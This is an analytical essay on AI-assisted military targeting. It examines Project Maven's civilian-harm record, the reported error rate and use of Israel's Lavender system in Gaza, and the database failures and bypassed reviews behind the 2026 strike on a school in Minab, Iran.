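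Some operators switched off algorithms when they noticed a loss of accuracy, which Probasco considers justified scepticism. In 2024 the Corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology. Other users apparently checked less. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told Hendrix that the developers' model of a targeting decision had involved people at six points. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

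### The Barisha strike

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article The Intercept published with Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost an arm.

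The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book, and Shabibi connects that role to Barakat's account, which NPR had recorded years earlier.

If that connection is right, the software correctly reported a vehicle, and an accuracy test would not count an error. The mistake was deciding that the people inside were a threat, which the detection could not establish. The detection still mattered, because without it the commander might not have known the vehicle was there. A system with perfect precision and recall for vehicles would also have detected it, and the attack might still have happened.

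Outsiders often cannot tell whether Maven played a part in a strike. In February 2024 the United States carried out 85 air strikes in one night against Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But the military said it could not tell whether AI had been used in the strike that caused the casualty, according to *Проект Maven* on the Latvian news site Press.lv.

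### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi tried to get around this secrecy by comparing totals from Airwars, which has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The article compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows give The Intercept's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny, and the last row is derived from them.

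| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 or so deaths reflect more harm per strike, but the evidence for that increase is weak because there were so few strikes. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

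Other changes could explain both increases. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of US Africa Command, said the looser rules allowed faster strikes. It also quotes a man with experience of both the African and Afghan campaigns, who said that strikes in Africa had to pass fewer checks.

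The timing makes it still harder to isolate Maven's effect. The new, looser rules came about nine months before the software, so the "before" period includes some strikes under them. Because the operators at Baledogle soon disconnected Maven, the "after" period must include time when they were not using it.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including incidents, which help expose covert American strikes, can also lead trackers to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007 and lists five deaths that US forces had confirmed. The minimums in the table add up to 104 for only four of those years, so the new analysis probably uses broader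 criteria or newer data.

The Intercept concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, though they are also compatible with a small benefit that the looser rules outweighed. The Intercept does not claim that Maven caused the increase, and says that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of its reply includes no data on harm.

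### Does the software have to learn in combat?

Cukor argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was ready was the only way to improve it and for soldiers to learn how to use it and when to trust it. Several parts of Maven's history support this. The stored footage was useless, so the team needed current video from people flying missions. Operators in Somalia saw within days that the flickering made the software unusable, and they helped fix the display. The Ukraine algorithms recovered because engineers obtained pictures of the tanks the algorithms had to detect.

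Supporters of the programme add that delaying it can also lead to deaths. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, which did not involve Maven, killed ten civilians. One Maven team member wrote that they would have lived if Google, whose employees protested against the project in 2018, had not held it back. Software might have drawn attention to people near the target, but it would not necessarily have shown that the target was innocent, and it did not do so at Barisha.

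The harm an early error could do depended on how people used the output. A cloud labelled as a school bus only wasted an analyst's time. Missing a person did no harm as long as analysts watched the video as carefully as before, but it could be fatal if they had stopped watching, or if a cell of 20 had replaced one of 2,000 and nobody was left to look at unmarked images. A false detection of a vehicle was a nuisance on an intelligence screen, but much more dangerous in front of an officer approving detections in quick succession. Operators in Somalia noticed the early errors and could ignore them, so those errors are not good evidence that it is safe to learn from errors in the same way once the software feeds directly into targeting.

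Manson told Hendrix that military planners expect to take more risk at sea than in a city, where a missed shot would hit civilians instead of water. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything the software detects there will be hostile, so the base rate is high and even a mediocre algorithm can have good precision. The planners would still have to keep their own ships out of the area.

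Much of the learning did not require risking a strike. In one case, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot the shepherd. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. That test used footage from a real operation and endangered nobody. The team could also have run new algorithms on live video without showing the results to the people who decided on strikes, then compared them with those people's own judgments. The 18th Airborne Corps' exercises gave developers regular contact with users without the risk of a real strike. These methods would not have produced everything Cukor wanted, especially the trust of soldiers in the field, and commanders might have been slower to share data with a project that gave them nothing in return. But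 the methods could have revealed most of the faults operators found in Somalia.

Learning from use also depends on tracing errors back to the software. Maven's engineers did this well with tanks in the snow, where the failure was obvious and the Army wanted it fixed overnight. This worked much less well for civilian deaths. The military rejected Barakat's claim and could not say whether its software had been involved in al-Rawi's case, so the developers had little to learn from either.

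## Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to intelligence officers who used it, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The officers say the army found that about 10 percent of the people it flagged had been flagged wrongly, and then decided to rely on it anyway. Abraham (2024) reported this in *‘Lavender’*, for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, after interviewing six of these officers. The Guardian's parallel report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). All six officers are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies central parts of what they said.

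### The demand for targets

Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted 240. Until then, by the officers' account, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each commander, an officer had to cross-check evidence of the person's role, find the address and establish when the target was there. That was manageable for a few dozen people. After the attack, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

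Political leaders also wanted more strikes. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

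The army already had software, called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation from November 2023, quotes the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi, who said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count targets produced, not targets struck. The strike rate rose much less. The last column here is calculated from the totals in +972's investigation.

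| Israeli operation in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021. In 2023 it kept striking targets at more than twice the earlier rates. The Gospel does not explain all of this increase, because half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which an army can decide to bomb without AI. But the software did remove the limit on the supply of targets, and staff had an incentive to use it. A source who worked in the army's targets division said that "we are judged according to how many targets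 we manage to generate". The IDF said in 2023 that the Gospel helped it do great damage to the enemy with minimal harm to non-combatants.

### How Lavender scored people

Unlike the Gospel, which marks buildings, Lavender marks people. According to Abraham's sources, it used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Its developers fed it information about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The system learned which features those people shared, looked for the same features in the rest of the population, and gave a high rating to anyone who had several of them.

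Abraham takes examples of such features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "target machine" but does not name Lavender. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch (2024) found similar methods in Israeli military publications, but cautioned that outsiders could not fully see what data Lavender used.

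Some of these features are weak evidence of militancy during a war. On 13 October the army told 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians in wartime "change phones all the time". A model trained in calmer conditions could easily mistake a displaced civilian for a militant, which would be a case of distribution shift.

A source who worked with the data science team said the training data was also flawed, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Lavender therefore learned to treat these employees' communication patterns as a sign of militancy when it assessed other civilians. Sources said it wrongly flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative,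 and people whose phone had once belonged to one.

Somebody also had to choose the rating at which a person became a target. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre said of a system of this kind in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". According to B., on days without enough highly rated people, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 people on it. B. said that when the army defined operatives more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers, who "don't really endanger soldiers".

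If B. is right, the army in effect weighed flagging a civilian against missing a fighter differently from day to day, depending on how many targets it had, even though the harm of killing a civilian stayed the same.

### The sample and the approval

At first, intelligence staff used Lavender's lists only as an aid. According to the sources, about two weeks into the war staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to ask why the system had flagged someone or look at the raw intelligence, and their superiors in effect asked them to treat its output as an order.

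Abraham does not say who gave the approval. The check was a better measurement than anything on the public record for Patriot or the early versions of Maven. Staff chose the names at random, and the result reached the people who made the decision. But the army then used this single figure to justify too much.

### What the 10 percent measured

The checkers sampled people whom Lavender had already flagged, so the 10 percent is a false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were civilians, they made up one in ten of the list but only about one in 600 of Gaza's residents.

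"Several hundred" is a fairly small sample. For an illustrative 300 people with 30 errors, the 95 percent interval is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{300}} = 0.10 \pm 0.034$$

or about 6.6 to 13.4 percent. Applied to 37,000 people, this gives roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrongly flagged. The interval covers only the luck of the draw, and it would be just as narrow if the checkers had used a poor definition or the army had lowered the threshold the next day.

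The threshold could easily matter more than the sample size, because lowering it adds the least reliable names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff drew the sample from a list of 20,000 people, 10 percent of them civilians, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, 30 percent of them civilians. The longer list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 civilians, or 19 percent. Abraham gives neither the threshold nor the length of the list at the time of the check.

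The figure also depends on who counts as an operative. Abraham writes that the check was for "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be a correct result under the first definition but an error under the second. One source asked whether people who help Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, count as operatives.

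The totals raise a similar doubt. If Lavender was right about 90 percent of 37,000 people, it had found 33,300 operatives. Yet Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. That estimate is rough, and members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference. But that would mean Lavender found nearly every militant in Gaza with few mistakes, and it seems at least as likely that the definition of an operative was loose. Even a correctly identified militant may be wounded or have surrendered, and the Lieber Institute notes that such systems cannot assess whether the law protects a person from attack.

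A correct name could still lead to the wrong person or house. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when an operative had given a phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Checking names against intelligence files might not reveal these mistakes. The army also used a tracking program called Where's Daddy? to alert officers when a flagged person entered the family home, but hours could pass before the strike. One source told Abraham about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. and had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. As an illustration, if 90 percent of the names were right and 80 percent of those people were still at home, 72 percent of the strikes would hit a house with the intended operative in it.

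Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly flagged. The number killed may differ because the list grew and shrank, the army did not attack everyone on it, and some strikes missed their target. The sources also disagree about how long the attacks on junior militants lasted. An officer called E. said they took place only in the first week or two, after which the army wanted to save bombs. Another said everyone marked by Lavender went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, many of the attacks on junior militants came before the army approved the lists.

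Wrongly flagged people were probably a small share of the civilians killed in these strikes. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with 10 civilians. Suppose the army carried out 100 such strikes, 10 of them against wrongly identified people, and everyone in each house died. The dead would be 90 operatives and 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would have prevented the 10 mistaken strikes and spared 110 of those civilians. The other 900 would still have died, because the army had decided to bomb operatives in their homes and accept those deaths. Ben Daniel similarly argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", since a more accurate system can lead an army to carry out many more attacks.

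### The checks that remained

Officers still checked each junior target before a strike. B. said that he took about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male, usually from the voice. The army assumed that any flagged woman was a mistake, because the military wings had no women. B. did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human". The check could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but it would miss a male police officer or a brother with a borrowed phone.

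One source said that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. According to B., the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. The sources said that the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths for low-ranking targets. Abraham compares this with the American air war against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten said that the limit for a low-level commander in that war was typically zero and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission. Three sources said that the Israeli army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save more expensive bombs, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

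The limit did stop some strikes. B. complained that a limit of five made it "really difficult for us to attack", because whole families were at home. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* stresses that even Abraham's sources described assessing civilian harm as a condition for bombing.

However, the limit depended on an estimate of how many people were in the house. The sources told Abraham that software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left. If half had left, a house with 10 residents was counted as having five. Staff no longer watched houses to see who was there, and the army once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

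This method probably undercounted the people in the houses that the army bombed. Families tend to leave together, so many houses in a half-empty neighbourhood are either full or empty. An alert that the target had just come home suggested that the house was full. A house of 30 people in such a neighbourhood would have met a limit of 15 even if all 30 were inside.

After a strike on a junior target, officers often did not know who had died. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had listened to relatives' phone calls to find out, but the sources said the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. The air force told officers whether the building had blown up. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it. The army could hardly have found out whether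 the 10 percent figure still held without knowing whom it had killed.

### Why officers accepted the errors

One intelligence officer defended the lists by arguing that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time. The officer said there was no time in war to investigate every target, so for a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error", including the risk of attacking the wrong person.

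The army had options between the old procedure, which could not have handled tens of thousands of people, and a 20-second check. Half an hour on each of 37,000 people comes to 18,500 hours, or about 15 days for 100 analysts working 12 hours a day. Kochavi had described a targets division with hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work, and half an hour might not have settled whether someone was a militant, but it would at least have let an analyst read the intelligence behind the rating.

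Another source said "mistakes were treated statistically". An officer might not know whether Lavender was right about a particular person, but knew that it was usually right and went ahead. This reasoning is sound if the average is all anyone can know, but the army often had, or could have looked up, evidence about the individual, such as that he or she worked for the civil defence service.

B. defended Lavender by saying that everyone in the operations room, including B., had lost people on 7 October, and that B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". An angry person with wide discretion might have made more mistakes than Lavender, but none of the sources gave an error rate for human analysts, so there is no way to tell. Without Lavender, though, those soldiers could not have produced a list of 37,000 people, and fewer strikes might have meant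 fewer mistaken deaths even at a higher error rate. B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". If so, Lavender may have made officers more willing to strike as well as more consistent.

Some of the officers saw little value in the targets. One called them "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill an ordinary soldier. Their low value was a reason not to use much time or guided bombs on them. It also meant that each strike offered the army less benefit to weigh against the risk of killing the wrong people.

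### The Israeli military's account

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denies using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It describes the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and any further restrictions. The IDF also says that it must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for every target, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive.

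The IDF also says that Hamas places its fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools, a claim that Abraham's sources partly confirmed. It describes unguided bombs as standard weapons that its aircraft release with high precision, and says that a clear majority of the munitions in its strikes were guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by NZ Herald, the IDF said that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

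This is plausible for some uses. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted by The Jerusalem Post, explains that software can compare weapons and directions of attack to direct the blast toward open ground instead of the building next door. But a force that reduces the harm from each strike this way can also use another program to find many more people to strike.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A database can also produce ratings, and officers can treat a list as approved for attack even if the army never formally approved it. UPI observed that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. Opinio Juris notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce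 targets on a large scale.

The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is harder to believe. In the 2023 lecture, a senior officer said that a system that compared people with known militants had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021. The IDF may mean that such software only suggests people to analysts, who then decide. But the evidence for the sample check, the 10 percent figure and the approval comes only from the officers, and the IDF gave no error rate in its reply. Whether the army could lawfully have relied on such a list is a separate question. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) discusses an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates humanitarian law.

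### The figures reported in 2026

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that the film builds on the earlier investigations, so any findings it repeats from them are not necessarily new evidence.

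The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports new figures for Lavender from one interviewee, who puts its margin of error at 15 percent and says it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The interviewee also says Lavender "certainly" recommended targeting thousands of people who were not members.

These figures could be consistent with the earlier ones. Some people have more than one phone, so 60,000 numbers might belong to 37,000 people. The error rate might have been higher at a lower threshold, or later in the war, when more people had moved and exchanged phones. If 15 percent is a share of the phone numbers, 9,000 to 10,500 numbers were wrong, but that is not a count of people or deaths.

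The new rate is weaker evidence than the old one because it comes from a single interviewee, with no description of how it was measured. The Times of Israel also criticises the film for not verifying testimony, for not asking the IDF to respond before release, and for subtitles that add words. In one case, a soldier said that a man and his entire family were in a home, and the subtitle added that they "will die". The same article reports that the IDF acknowledges that Lavender exists and says that a person's inclusion in it cannot be the only basis for an attack.

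The article also reports that senior IDF officials estimate that two to three civilians died for every militant, or around 50,000 civilians among about 73,000 dead. This ratio covers the whole war, including ground combat, so it does not show how many civilians died in strikes on people Lavender had flagged. It is far below the reported limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, but those limits were maximums for a single strike, not averages.

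## The Minab school strike in the 2026 Iran war

The Israeli officers who described Lavender could give an error rate, but nobody has published one for the targets that US forces attacked in Iran in 2026. The known weakness there was in the data rather than the software. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US records still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), although it had been a school for years.

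A September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people. Most of the evidence about how the strike came about comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg.

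### The pace of the campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After 38 days the White House counted more than 13,000, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, but The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

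In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also reports a reduction "from weeks to hours" for synchronising targeting across the Middle East. The two claims probably concern different steps, but Stanley does not break them down. The statement also describes AI as often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but it gives no error rate and does not mention Minab.

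Large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Over 24 hours, that is one target every 17 seconds instead of one every 86. Processing a target does not mean striking it, and even on the first day US forces struck far fewer than 5,000, so the software probably did not limit the campaign. The time people had to check targets was much scarcer.

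One of these models was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. In Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. These accounts are partly compatible, since a model can rank or summarise targets that people have put on a list. None of them describes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab record.

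### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside the IRGC compound. Satellite images show how the site changed, and the changes were not subtle.

| Date | At the site or in US records |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the building as part of the compound |
| By 2016 | A wall or fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Images show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
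| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a separate intelligence tool |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people in the courtyard |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the building and its grounds |

The school also had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An analyst could have identified it as a school from public sources.

The 2019 note did not help because the tool that held it had no link to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising an earlier Bloomberg report, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. It also cites The New York Times for the claim that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If that is right, old imagery is not a full explanation, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the pitch and the painted walls. The site's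 classification was older than the image, and apparently nobody compared the two.

The military had long known about faults in the database. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about these faults, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees MIDB and MARS, did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

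So officials knew that some records were out of date, but there is no sign that anyone had measured how many were wrong. They could have estimated this from a sample, but if analysts had checked 200 records and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1.5 percent, or 15 wrong targets among the first 1,000. Sampling can reveal that errors are common, but ruling out a rare one that kills more than a hundred children requires checking every target.

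### The warnings that commanders overrode

In July 2026 three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the MIDB and MARS databases had marked intelligence on Iranian targets as out of date and in need of review. Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the report, explains that a senior officer had to approve any site marked this way before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites, including the one in Minab. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

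This is the closest the case comes to a decision to accept a known risk. The commanders knew, or should have known, that the record was old. Nothing published so far suggests they knew the building was a school. It is also unclear whether anyone considered the warning on the Minab record individually or approved the record as part of a large batch.

That uncertainty matters because the warning may have been very common. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than 10 years old. If most fixed sites had the same warning, an officer could not have used it to identify which of them had changed. Rejecting every marked site might have removed a large part of the target list, and approving them all would have made the warning pointless, so the sensible response was to quickly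 recheck each one.

Analysts tried to do this but ran out of time. International Business Times UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that after President Trump decided to go to war, analysts had to update thousands of records. They began with mobile missile sites and aircraft, which could immediately threaten American forces, and gave fixed sites lower priority. Meanwhile, senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed the military for more targets.

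There is a good case for starting with the missiles, because a launcher's last known position may be useless within hours and a launcher that analysts miss can kill people. But this order of priority reflected the danger to US forces, not to civilians. A building's use can easily change over a decade, and because the base was not going to move, analysts could have checked the building in any of those years.

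The check need not have taken long. If analysts had spent 15 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, comparing a recent image with an old one and searching for the location online, the work would have taken 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Some sites would have needed longer, and the same people were busy looking for missile launchers. Still, 15 minutes might well have been enough to identify a school that had its own website.

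The military would probably have lost little by waiting. Centcom (US Central Command, which ran the campaign) wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC navy was a high priority. This was a reason to hit the naval base on the first day, but a much weaker reason to hit every building whose record was out of date. Centcom could have removed one doubtful building from the target list and still struck the rest of the base.

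### The reviews before the strike

Minab was a deliberate target. In March 2026, former military officials described the usual review of such targets in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers look over the target list again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images and find changes. The officials did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The comparison could have revealed the error, but a reviewer who saw only the old record, with no earlier image beside the current one, would have had little reason to request it.

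Target vetting, the optional check on the underlying intelligence, might not have depended on such a suspicion. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field after two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that he could hardly find people for these jobs in 2017.

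In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The software mostly saves time on assembling and matching information. Retrieving a record faster does not make it more current, and analysts who spend hours on a list have more chances to notice that something is wrong.

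According to officials involved in the inquiry, some Centcom staff thought Maven would flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target. It is not clear where they got this idea. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

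This differs slightly from ordinary automation bias, because staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That inference works only if the software checks for the problem, and here it did not. Patriot's developers, conversely, relied on operators to catch the system's mistakes, but the operators were not checking for them.

The two sets of leaks are hard to reconcile. If MIDB and MARS had marked the records as old, it is strange that staff were waiting for Maven to flag this. The marks may not have carried over into Maven, in which case its users would have seen a record that looked current. Or the marks may have carried over, and commanders had already overridden them. No published account establishes which happened, although the answer would greatly affect how much blame belongs to the design of the software.

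### The civilian-harm teams

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed another check before the war by dismantling most of the Pentagon teams that worked to reduce civilian harm. The Biden administration had built up these teams after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, and they had about 200 people at one time, according to a ProPublica figure cited by Straight Arrow News. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed roughly 90 percent of the staff on several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from 10 members to one, though ProPublica reports that officials later refilled a few posts.

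These teams did not review the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials from the inquiry said that the teams had too few staff and that somebody had decided not to involve them in planning. More staff alone would not have guaranteed a review.

The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. But while intelligence staff started from the target record and asked whether it was good enough to act on, a civilian-harm team maps the civilians and civilian buildings in an area, whatever the record contains. A team that looked for schools near the naval base would have had a good chance of finding one less than 100 yards away and noticing that its location matched a building on the strike list.

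The cut from 10 people to one also reduced how many targets could be reviewed. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 10 people 25 hours each, or one person 250 hours. A full review takes more than 15 minutes per target, so even the original team would have had to concentrate on the riskiest ones. Military bases next to housing or former base buildings would have been an obvious place to start.

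### People, old data or AI

In the days after the strike, many critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the result. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirming that the military used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war, but this did not answer the question about the school.

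Less than a week later, Albergotti's sources said that people were to blame. They said that the United States had compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. According to them, analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare many images and search far more documents than an analyst can.

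Later evidence strongly supports the first part of this account. The wrong classification was years old, and the building was on file before Maven processed it. The claim about what AI would have done is more speculative. Software that searched the internet for every target might well have found the school, but nobody seems to have set up Maven to do that. Albergotti's sources were describing usual practice and did not know which reviews had taken place for this target, so they could not rule out that people had relied too much on the software.

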